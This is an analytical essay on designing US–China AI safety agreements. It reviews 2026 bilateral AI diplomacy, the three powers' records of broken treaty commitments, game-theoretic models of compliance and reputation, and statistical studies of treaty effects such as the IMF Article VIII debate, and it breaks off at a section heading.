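# Designing AI safety agreements between states that have broken past commitments

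## AI agreements and the record of broken commitments

In an AI safety agreement between states, governments accept limits on how they, or the companies they regulate, develop and use AI, on the understanding that other governments will accept limits too. The United States and China matter most because their companies build the most capable AI models. In 2026 the two governments set up official talks on AI risks and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of incidents, but they did not commit to slowing AI development.

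Any step towards real limits on AI raises the question of trust, since the United States, China and Russia have each left earlier commitments or been accused of breaking them. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much that history matters. Some hold that states keep agreements largely to protect their reputations, while others think that reputation has little effect and that states comply when it suits them. This disagreement affects how far an AI agreement can rely on promises and how far it needs inspection, narrow terms and penalties.

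### US–China AI diplomacy in 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a bilateral AI dialogue but gave no date. The US government issued no similar statement at the time, as the American think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

Relations over AI then got worse before they got better. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the charge groundless. Twelve days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents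 that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), who covered the meeting in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that earlier lines of communication had a patchy record, citing 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

A near miss may have added urgency. On 18 September CNN reported that in the spring an AI tool had produced a false intelligence report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. US forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, infers from the order of the dates that the episode is linked to the incident channel. Neither government had publicly made that link.

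The leaders met in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has three sentences on AI, which The Korea Times reprinted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI), schedule the next exchange "by November 2026", and provide for a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese statement, available in English as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has nearly the same three sentences, but with "AI" instead of "SI" and "in November" instead of "by November". It also includes a plan for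 the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

Neither passage defines an incident, sets a threshold or deadline for an alert, or gives either side a way to check what the other reports or leaves out. The two governments had also not publicly settled who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chinese accounts show that Beijing knew of the gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, wrote that the negotiators had run short of time and left the specifics for November. Its list of those specifics, in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, includes what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how fast, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Huxiu adds the question of who decides whether a threat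 to national security is serious, a power Beijing does not want Washington to hold alone.

As far as public accounts show, the November meeting clarified little of this. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The aggregator BigGo Finance reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails"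 in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but that phrase still needs confirmation from either government.

Bessent described the most specific result to CNBC on 20 November. According to the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the scope of the understanding in two ways. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version would leave smaller operations unrestricted. A week later, Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The dialogue's wider agenda also looked open, since on 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri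 was still proposing, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that it next discuss developers' duties before they release a system.

### What an agreement might limit, and the fear of holding back alone

Duties to inform are the easiest for a government to accept. A state could promise to report a model that escapes its operators' control, or to share its testing methods. Limits on the use of AI go further, and the Shenzhen understanding is one example, if it holds. The most demanding agreements would restrict AI development, for instance through a cap on compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models), a ban on releasing models that fail certain safety tests, or a pause in work on systems that improve other AI systems.

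One-sided restraint becomes frightening when an agreement limits AI development. If two governments promise to cap the size of training runs and only one keeps the promise, that state loses ground commercially and perhaps militarily. It also doesn't gain the safety it wanted, because the other state may still build a dangerous system. So a government can sincerely prefer mutual restraint to a race and still refuse to go first.

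*A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in September, says Trump argued that tighter regulation could let China overtake the United States. He has said repeatedly that the nation that leads in AI "wins". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just called for a slowdown on safety grounds and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". In the same essay, he wanted the United States to keep its restrictions on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of fearmongering and confrontation, and the state-run *Global Times* called the proposals containment.

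Beijing's worry is slightly different from Washington's. An equal cap would tend to keep American firms ahead, so China could lose even if everyone complied with the agreement. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that might stop it from catching up. Both worries grow as the gap narrows. Huxiu cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a ranking built from users' votes, enough to win about 55 per cent of direct comparisons. Votes on chat answers are a poor guide to the hardest technical work, where the American lead may be larger. But if the lead is only a few months, a few months of secret training could reverse it.

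### The record of the three powers

A rival's past conduct is part of the evidence on whether it would cheat. Russia's record is also relevant because Russia is the other party to most of the nuclear treaties that serve as models for AI proposals.

"Breaking a promise" can mean several things. A state violates an agreement when it breaks a commitment that still binds it. It withdraws when it leaves the agreement, usually by a route the agreement allows, so that its duties end. A state may also fall short because it lacks the money, technology or administrative control to do what it promised. The United States and Russia both missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, but they kept destroying their declared stocks under international inspection until they had finished. Each problem calls for a different remedy. Inspectors can catch violations but can't prevent a lawful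 withdrawal, for which the length of the notice period matters more. When a state lacks capacity, extra time or technical help will do more than a penalty.

The largest recent set of withdrawals is American. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, the White House told federal agencies to stop funding and taking part in more than 60 international organisations, ranging from cyber-crime forums to public-health groups. The government also moved to leave the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty beneath the Paris Agreement. The memorandum cites a State Department review that found the organisations' work contrary to US interests. Inside Climate News, in *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*, quoted the Oxford political scientist Federica Genovese, who expected cooperation to become "more cynical, more hierarchical and more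 forceful". She made that forecast in the week of the announcement, and such an effect is much harder to measure than to predict. Some legal experts doubted whether executive action alone could complete all these withdrawals, and thought an answer might take months or years.

The table sets out the best-known charges against each government, with that government's own account.

| State | Commitment | What happened, or what others allege | The government's own account | Kind of case |
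|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Left in 2018 and restored sanctions while inspectors still reported Iranian compliance | The deal was one-sided, lapsed too soon and ignored missiles | Exit from a political deal that had no exit clause; critics call it a violation |
| United States | INF Treaty on medium-range missiles, 1987 | Gave notice and left in 2019 | Russia had already broken the treaty | Withdrawal |
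| United States | 2012 deadline for destroying chemical weapons | Finished in 2023 | Safety, environmental and technical problems slowed the work | Mainly capacity |
| United States | Membership of more than 60 international bodies | Ordered its exit in January 2026 | The bodies' work ran counter to US interests | Withdrawal, with some legal doubt |
| China | Joint Declaration with Britain on Hong Kong, 1984 | Britain says that the 2020 security law and later election changes broke promises of autonomy | Hong Kong is an internal matter, and the law restored order | Violation; Beijing denies it |
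| China | Pledge to the United States against commercial cyber-theft, 2015 | US officials say that the theft resumed within a few years | China opposes hacking and is itself a victim of it | Violation; Beijing denies it |
| China | "Phase One" trade deal with the United States, 2020 | Bought far less than it had promised | The pandemic and broken supply chains got in the way | Failure to perform; will or capacity in dispute |
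| Russia | Budapest Memorandum on Ukraine's security, 1994 | Seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded Ukraine in 2022 | It had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, and a "coup" in Kyiv changed the situation | Violation; Moscow denies it |
| Russia | INF Treaty, 1987 | The United States and its allies say that Russia fielded a banned missile | The missile's range is legal, and US launchers in Europe broke the treaty | Violation; Moscow denies it |
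| Russia | New START nuclear treaty, 2010 | Refused inspections, then suspended its participation in 2023 | US support for Ukraine made inspections unacceptable | Suspension, which the treaty did not provide for; Washington calls it a violation |

Ranking the three states by their number of rows in the table would be misleading, because China has joined fewer bilateral arms treaties than the other two and so has had fewer to leave. The table also omits the promises that governments kept, which rarely make news. For example, the United States and Russia both met New START's limits on deployed warheads by the 2018 deadline, in a period when they agreed on very little else.

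### Compliance, reputation and the shape of an agreement

Compliance is behaviour that matches what an agreement requires, whether or not the agreement caused it. The United States might comply fully with the Shenzhen understanding without changing anything it does, because a 2012 Pentagon directive already required that commanders and operators be able to exercise human judgment over the use of force. Depth is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would do without it. A shallow agreement can have a perfect compliance record and very little effect. Scope is the range of activities an agreement covers, and it differs between Bessent's "any military decisions" and "major military actions".

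Verification is how one party checks whether another is complying. Satellite photographs can show missile silos but not whether a human takes part in a decision, and an army could remove that person from the process with a software change. A pledge on military AI would therefore be hard to verify even if both governments wanted checks, and the accounts of Shenzhen describe none.

A state's reputation is what others believe about its reliability, based on its past conduct, so one act can give it different reputations with different observers. The American exit from the Iran nuclear deal dismayed European governments that had helped negotiate it and pleased Israel, which had opposed it. It is unclear which part of the American record Chinese officials would consider before signing an AI agreement, or whether they would blame broken commitments on the country or only on the president at the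 time.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that an incident channel does not need strategic trust first, because it starts from vulnerabilities that both countries share. That is plausible, since a state that cheats on a channel can do little worse than stay silent. But a state that cheats on a training cap could end up with the stronger AI. If states' promises are worth little, a cap needs some other way to keep them in compliance.

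## Models of reputation and self-enforcing agreements

No court can compel the United States or China to keep an AI agreement, so a cap on training runs would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given how the other will respond. The standard model of such agreements is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and cheating. It is a crude model of diplomacy, but it shows how far good verification or a valuable reputation can offset a strong temptation to cheat.

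### When compliance pays

Suppose two governments agree to cap their training runs, and in each period, say a year, each either complies or secretly cheats. A government's payoff for the period is T (the temptation) if it cheats while the other complies, R (the reward) if both comply, P if there is no agreement, and S (the "sucker's payoff") if it complies while the other cheats. In a prisoner's dilemma T > R > P > S, so both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does best by cheating while the other complies. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that cheating is the only rational choice if they meet once. If they expect to keep meeting, a government that cheats can lose the other's cooperation in later periods.

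The size of that loss depends on two more quantities. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. The detection probability q is the chance that the other side discovers cheating in the period when it happens. We assume for now that discovery ends the agreement for good, so both sides get P from then on. We also assume that the victim can't tell from its own results that the other side has cheated, which is reasonable for secret training.

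A state that cheats once gains T − R immediately. With probability 1 − q nobody notices, and it goes back to complying. With probability q the agreement collapses, which costs the cheater R − P in every later period. Discounted to the present, those losses add up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

T − R ≤ δq(R − P)/(1 − δ).

Solving for q gives the lowest detection probability that keeps a state in compliance:

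q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

Take R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. If T = 5, q must be at least (0.1 × 2)/(0.9 × 2), or about 0.11, so inspectors need to catch only one cheater in nine. If T = 15, q must be at least about 0.67. If T is above 21, q would have to exceed 1, so even perfect inspection would not deter cheating. Nobody has measured the stakes of AI development in these units, so the figures only show how quickly the need for verification grows with the temptation to cheat.

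They also show that there are remedies other than better inspection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building compliance checks into AI hardware, uses a similar model of two racing states. It concludes that an agreement is most stable when it least improves the first defector's chance of winning the race, which amounts to lowering T. Agreements that do more to reduce the risk of a catastrophe are also more stable, because both sides then lose more by returning to the race (R − P is larger).

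### Reputation as an extra penalty

So far the cheater loses only the agreement that it broke. It may also lose cooperation in other matters, because governments that hear of the violation become less willing to make deals with it. Call the value of that lost cooperation F, the reputation loss. The condition becomes

T − R ≤ δq[(R − P)/(1 − δ) + F].

With T = 5 and a detection probability of 0.3, a state complies even if F is zero. With T = 15 and the same detection probability, it complies only if F is at least about 24. The state would then have to value its reputation elsewhere more than the AI agreement itself, which is worth only 20 more than a race from the next period onwards. Much of the scholarly dispute about reputation is in effect about the size of F.

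The standard case for reputation comes from the legal scholar Andrew Guzman. His *Reputation and International Law* (2006) assumes that states are selfish and have no special respect for law. Even so, a state with a good reputation can make credible promises and obtain larger concessions in return, which gives it a reason to keep promises that have become inconvenient. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, summarises the three enforcement mechanisms in Guzman's later book. Under reciprocity, the other side stops cooperating too, which is the (R − P)/(1 − δ) term in the formula. Reputation is the F term. Retaliation is a deliberate punishment, such as a trade sanction, and is the hardest to rely on because it also harms the state that carries it out. When a violation harms many states, each would rather leave the punishment to another, which Thompson calls the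 sanctioners' dilemma.

Reputation changes only when a state does something that others didn't expect. In Guzman's model, observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as it gives up less than some amount X by doing so, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount Y. Say that X is 10 and Y is 4. If a treaty asks a state to forgo a gain of 2, everyone expects compliance, so keeping the promise earns no credit. At 7, observers expect a trusted state to comply, so cheating does real damage to its reputation. At 12 (T − R when T = 15), they expect even the trusted state to cheat, so it loses no reputation when it does. F may therefore be smallest when the temptation is greatest. Guzman accepts that other interests outweigh the effect of law more often in national security than in trade.

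The same reasoning explains why a state with a bad record may have little reputation left to lose. If Beijing already expects Washington to abandon an AI agreement when the presidency changes hands, an exit will hardly lower Beijing's opinion of Washington. But a distrusted state can still improve its reputation by complying when others don't expect it to. Its decision depends on the gap between the reputation it would have after complying and the one it would have after being caught in a violation. That gap could matter even to a state with a poor record if it expects to need many more agreements, though Guzman notes that a state may find that rebuilding its reputation demands too much sacrifice to be worthwhile.

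### One reputation or several

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that established states have many reputations, rather than the single one assumed so far. They observe that the same state often keeps some kinds of agreement much better than others, which would be odd if every breach affected every relationship. They attribute this to changes in the burden of compliance. A recession, for example, may make a trade promise painful to keep but leave a pesticide treaty unaffected. When a state breaks an agreement, others therefore have reason to doubt its word only on agreements whose burden depends on the same kinds of shock and which the state values no more than the one it broke. In the 1990s, for example, UN officials knew that the United States was behind on its dues, while NATO officials knew that it paid its NATO bills, and each group planned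 accordingly.

Under these two conditions, Washington's departure from climate and public-health bodies in 2026 would give Beijing little evidence about whether it would keep an AI cap. The pressures behind the departure have little to do with AI competition, and Washington would probably value a working cap more highly. China's alleged return to commercial cyber-theft is more informative, since a desire to catch up in technology could drive both that and cheating on a cap. Breaking an AI agreement would have larger consequences, because if a state was known to value the agreement highly, others would also doubt the security and technology promises it valued less. Downs and Jones think that breaches in trade and security damage a state's reputation more widely than breaches of environmental or human rights treaties, because shocks such as recessions and military crises affect so many other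 commitments. So a record of minor breaches may be weak evidence about whether a state would keep an AI cap, while F for breaking the cap could still be substantial.

Downs and Jones admit that their theory requires governments to make difficult judgments about how similar two treaties' costs are and how much another state values each treaty. In practice, officials may make cruder distinctions. Guzman disagrees with them about what the theory would imply if it were right, arguing that separate reputations can strengthen compliance in the areas a state cares about. If only a state's conduct in trade affects its trading reputation, each trade decision matters more to that reputation.

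The distinction also affects what counts as evidence of F. States sometimes answer a violation in one area with a penalty in another, as when the United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights. Downs and Jones classify that as coercion. Washington was using trade to press China to change its policy, not reacting to a belief that China's human rights record made it a less reliable trading partner. Such a penalty can deter cheating even if nobody's trust in the violator changes, but some government has to be willing to impose it.

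### Leaders who do not bear the cost

Even a large F matters only if the people who decide whether to cheat care about it. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objects that a government makes this decision but may be out of office before the damage to the state's reputation arrives. If a government counts only half of the damage, F in the example above has to be about 49 instead of 24. The share a government counts also varies over time. An American president may care more about the country's standing abroad in the first year of a term than when seeking re-election, and a dictator facing a revolt may hardly care at all.

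Observers may blame a violation on the leader. Brewster's example is the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay under President George W. Bush. If other governments attributed American conduct to that administration's views, a successor could repair the country's reputation quickly. If they blamed the voters, repair would take several elections. If they blamed the wide discretion that the American system gives any president in wartime, repair might take a constitutional change. The reputation belongs to the state only in the last case, and a single government then has less reason to try to change it because it can do so little.

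Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that the decision-makers in several of the states the West finds most threatening, including China and Russia, had stayed much the same for years. Beijing may therefore have a more lasting reputation to protect than Washington does, in which case reputation would constrain the two sides unequally.

Brewster raises another difficulty that is especially serious for AI. The usual reputational penalty for a violator is exclusion from later agreements, but this harms everyone if those agreements depend on the violator. Excluding a large polluter from the next climate treaty, for example, would do more damage than its original breach. A safety agreement among leading AI powers has few possible members, and if China cheated, the United States could hardly find another partner to replace it.

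Blandford argues that F is larger than such reasoning suggests, because scholars have counted only the treaties that a violator misses out on. Breaking a security commitment can also make a state look dangerous. Its rivals then arm themselves and form alliances against it, and other states withhold informal help such as military bases or votes at the United Nations. These costs would be large, but they are hard to separate from reactions to the conduct itself, since a state that secretly built a far more powerful AI system would alarm its rivals whether or not it had signed anything. Blandford holds that a breach adds to the alarm because it crosses a line that everyone had agreed on, which makes it easier for other states to respond together.

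Theory can't settle which side is right. Brewster complains that scholars can always rescue a reputational explanation by assuming that F was high when a state complied and low when it didn't. Without an independent estimate of F, which statistical studies of broken commitments have tried to provide, the explanation can't predict whether a state will comply.

### Trust and the decision to sign

The compliance condition concerns a state's own temptation. Before it signs, a government also has to judge its partner. Let t be the chance, as the government sees it, that the partner will comply. If the government signs and complies, it gets R with probability t and S with probability 1 − t. If it stays out, it gets P. Signing is worthwhile when tR + (1 − t)S is at least P, which gives

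t ≥ (P − S)/(R − S).

With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is one third. If the agreement limits the harm from the other side's cheating so that S = 0.8, the threshold falls to 9 per cent, and a government that thinks its partner will probably cheat can still reasonably sign. If cheating could leave the honest side hopelessly behind, so that S = −20, the government would need to be 91 per cent sure that its partner would comply. The compliance condition does not include S, so terms that protect the honest side can make a treaty easier to sign without making anyone more likely to keep it.

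Jervis made the same point in words, writing that the fear of exploitation "most strongly drives the security dilemma". The security dilemma is the problem that one state's efforts to protect itself often make others less safe. A state that can survive a rival's cheating has time to see what the rival does, so it need not cheat first out of fear. Jervis's ideal is a state that would suffer little if others cheated on an arms control agreement but would lose a great deal in the long run if cooperation collapsed.

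Trust can also change. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows that well-meaning states can reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A costly signal is a cooperative act that a state planning to exploit its partner would find too risky. Talk isn't enough, because an aggressive state would say the same things.

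*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a numerical version of the model. Each state is either benign or hostile. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its partner, so for it T is less than R. A hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting its partner. Both types get 0 if neither state cooperates and −1 if the other exploits them. Each state knows its own type and believes the other is benign with probability t. They play twice, and the first round is a smaller version of the second, with all payoffs multiplied by a factor α.

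If the first round is too small, a hostile state will cooperate to win trust it can abuse in the second. If the first round is too large, even a benign state won't take the risk. In between, benign states cooperate and hostile ones don't, so a single round reveals which is which. With these payoffs, and with t below one half, that middle range runs from α = 2t to α = 2t/(1 − 2t). When t is one third, the first round can be anywhere from two thirds of the size of the second to twice its size. When t is 0.1, it must be between 20 and 25 per cent of the second. A suitable first step always exists, as Kydd's theory holds, but when distrust is deep the range is narrow and negotiators could easily miss it. An AI incident channel is probably too small. A government that planned to cheat on a later training cap would lose almost nothing by running the channel honestly, so its good behaviour there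 would reveal little.

Yoder and Haynes also tested the model in a laboratory, where 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, played the game for money, yielding 8,046 observations. The experimenters told each player the chance that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. First-round cooperation worked as a signal much as the theory predicts. The share of first-round cooperators who were benign rose from under 60 per cent when the first round was worth a fifth of the second to nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice as much. Cooperation between benign pairs was most common at middling stakes, but it was much rarer than the model predicts, and low initial trust reduced it more than predicted. When players began with only a one-in-three chance of a benign partner, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round even at middling stakes. Students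 playing for a dollar are an imperfect substitute for national leaders, but the shortfall is more telling because the researchers had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation. It suggests that two governments could fail to cooperate even if both wanted restraint.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The compliance condition depends on strong assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time, with no reputation loss and R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

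| Assumption | Detection probability needed if T = 5 | If T = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with δ = 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| The agreement resumes after three periods of punishment | 0.41 | Even certain detection fails |
| Leaders care less about the future, with δ = 0.8 | 0.25 | Even certain detection fails |
| Each side subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own | 0.39 | Even certain detection fails |
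| Undetected cheating gives a permanent advantage | 0.56 | 0.95 |

**Noise and forgiveness.** States rarely end an agreement permanently over one violation. Downs and Jones find few if any cases in which a state abandoned a treaty because of a breach and then refused to enter a similar one. One reason is that permanent punishment also hurts the punisher, so both sides are tempted to renegotiate. Another is that how hard it is to comply varies over time, and governments like to leave room for their own lapses. Members of the GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, accepted weak enforcement because many of them expected to want a temporary tariff at some point. A third reason is that evidence is noisy. An inspector may mistake a lawful data centre for a secret one, and a treaty that ends at the first alarm will eventually end because of a false one. Milder penalties avoid this,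 but they deter less and so require better detection.

A leader who expects to lose office soon gives less weight to the future, and a drop in δ from 0.9 to 0.8 makes the larger temptation impossible to deter. The model also treats a state as the same player throughout, but as Jervis observed, leaders who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind their successors to it. A government deciding whether to trust an AI agreement must therefore estimate t for people who are not yet in power.

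**Relative gains.** Each side in the original model cares only about its own results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that a state's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient". A state that pauses to work on safety while its rival races then becomes less secure by definition, and both sides end up spending as little on safety as they can. Applying the same idea to the payoffs here, with a coefficient of one half, more than triples the detection probability needed at T = 5 and raises the trust threshold for signing from one third to three quarters. With a coefficient of 1, each side's gain from mutual restraint cancels the other's, so restraint is worth no more than a race and no amount of inspection helps.

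That result depends on leaving the shared danger out of the states' payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) includes it and argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead alone. T is then smaller than R, so the compliance condition holds even without inspections. The paper concludes that a treaty would probably need little enforcement, although each state would still have to believe that the other saw the danger the same way. Governments don't yet talk as if they share this view of the danger. Trump's view that the leading nation "wins", for example, implies that T is well above R.

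**Breakout** is cheating for long enough to gain an advantage that later punishment cannot undo. Repeated interaction deters cheating only if the victim can still punish the cheater in a later round. In the last row of the table, a cheater caught in the first period returns to P, while one that escapes detection receives T forever. The condition then becomes q ≥ (T − R)/(δ(T − P)), and when T = 5, detection has to be five times as likely as before. The timing of detection now matters as much as its probability, because punishment is ineffective after the breakout.

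In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long a pause in frontier AI development could last between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The model assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme would progress faster the later it started. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, compared with less than six if it began two years in. The shorter that interval, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and in Gan's main example the cost of monitoring exceeds the value of the agreement after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures come from an illustrative scenario with assumed national payoffs, so the direction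 of the effect is more reliable than the exact durations.

Deterrence can also hold even when a breakout has a good chance of success. In the last row of the table, a detection probability of 0.56 is enough to deter a state when T = 5, but a state that tried anyway would escape detection about 44 per cent of the time. A government that is sure of its rival's calculations might accept those odds, but one that fears a reckless or misinformed rival would want inspections good enough to stop a breakout, a much higher standard than making one unprofitable on average.

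Reputation does little to restrain a state that has gained overwhelming power, because that state no longer needs its partners' good opinion. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They describe a "power shift problem", in which an aggressive government could behave well until it had a decisive advantage and then break its word, since the gains might far outweigh any damage to its reputation. States normally hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which works only if the others can still respond. A "type shift problem" adds to the risk, because even leaders with good intentions may change their minds once domination is within reach.

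Patell and Guest don't conclude that promises are useless. It is very uncertain whether AI can give any country such an advantage, and a rival that doubts it can, or that expects to catch up later, needs less reassurance. But governments would have to negotiate a cap before anyone knew whether such an advantage was possible. The more seriously they took the possibility of a breakout, the less they could rely on F.

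## Statistical studies of whether treaties change behaviour

If a treaty changes a state's behaviour, the state should act differently as a member than it would have as a non-member. Researchers cannot observe the same state in both situations at once, so they compare members with non-members, or compare countries before and after they join. These comparisons are hard to interpret because governments choose which treaties to join, and a government that signs a ban may never have much wanted to do what the ban forbids.

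### High compliance and shallow treaties

In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most states keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time. In their view, states that lapse have seldom made a calculated decision to cheat. More often the treaty's wording is ambiguous, or the government lacks the money, staff or administrative control to do what it promised. They therefore proposed mild remedies, such as clearer rules, dispute settlement and technical help. Scholars call this the management view of compliance. The rival enforcement view holds that states comply with demanding agreements because others would punish them for cheating. If the management view held for AI, negotiators could worry less about penalties and more about definitions, such as what counts as a training run.

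Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance is generally good and that states achieve it with little enforcement. But they argued that this is often because the treaties are shallow, meaning that they require little more than states would have done anyway.

The compliance condition for self-enforcing agreements gives the same result. If a treaty requires little, the extra gain from cheating, T − R, is small. If that gain is 0.1, mutual restraint is worth 0.5 more per period than no agreement, and δ = 0.9, then a 3 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. States would keep such a treaty with hardly any enforcement, as Chayes and Chayes observed, but would begin to need enforcement if the treaty required more. Downs and colleagues concluded that self-interest and enforcement both played a significant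 part in cases where states did break agreements and where selection biased the evidence less.

A selection effect is a distortion caused by existing differences between states that join a treaty and those that do not. A treaty *screens* if it attracts states that would comply anyway, and it *constrains* if it changes what its members do. Both produce a good compliance record, so researchers cannot distinguish them by counting kept promises.

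### The dispute over Article VIII

Political scientists have debated whether treaties change behaviour by studying a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A member that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises, among other things, not to restrict payments for current international transactions. An importer, for example, must be free to buy dollars to pay a foreign supplier. Governments that run short of foreign currency are tempted to impose such restrictions. The IMF does not directly reward states for accepting the article or punish them for declining it, and a state cannot formally withdraw its acceptance.

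The political scientist Beth Simmons argued in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) that governments accept Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement to reassure markets that doubt their intentions. Breaking this legal promise would damage a government's reputation. In her data, non-signatories restricted payments in 76 per cent of yearly observations and signatories in only 26 per cent. Much of that gap could come from differences in economic conditions, so she controlled for several, including growth, currency reserves and the use of IMF credit. Signatories were still up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments.

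Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, to examine what countries did before they signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and the fall began about four years before signature. After controlling for economic conditions, she found that countries within four years of signing were about 18 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than other non-signatories. Their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed.

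The IMF's practice helps explain this, because its staff generally pressed a country to remove its restrictions first and urged it to accept Article VIII only when it had largely done so. In a simple comparison, reforms that came before the legal promise would therefore look like its effects.

Von Stein doubted that governments made the early reforms to protect the reputation they would have after signing, which would mean the treaty did cause the change. Countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse later, which would be odd if they were protecting their reputations. Future signatories also restricted payments less than countries that never signed, even many years before signing, so the two groups seem to have differed from the start.

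### Correcting for what nobody can measure

Statistical controls adjust only for differences that researchers have measured. Suppose a new finance minister believes in open markets, lifts the restrictions and then signs Article VIII. No data set records the minister's beliefs, so a standard regression will attribute their effect to the treaty.

Von Stein used a selection model to estimate how much influence such hidden factors have. One equation predicts whether a country signs, and two others predict whether it restricts payments, one for signatories and one for non-signatories. The model estimates the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the errors in the signing equation and the errors in each of the other two. If countries that sign unexpectedly also restrict payments less than their measured characteristics would suggest, some hidden factor is probably behind both. The correlation for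 signatories was −0.53, which is strong evidence that hidden factors made countries both more likely to sign and less likely to impose restrictions. For non-signatories it was −0.34, which was too uncertain to rule out chance.

She then calculated how likely an average non-signatory would be to restrict payments with and without signing, holding the hidden factors constant. Signing lowered the probability by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted its restrictions, but had almost no effect from the second year on. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect that a standard model had found, depending on how long a country had gone without restrictions.

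This evidence suggests that Article VIII mostly selects countries already inclined to comply. Governments that do not intend to keep their payments open are unlikely to make the political effort needed to qualify. Investors can therefore learn something about a government's intentions from its signature, even if the legal duty has little force. Von Stein also thought that the IMF was better at keeping unreliable countries out than at persuading every reliable one to sign.

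### Simmons and Hopkins reply

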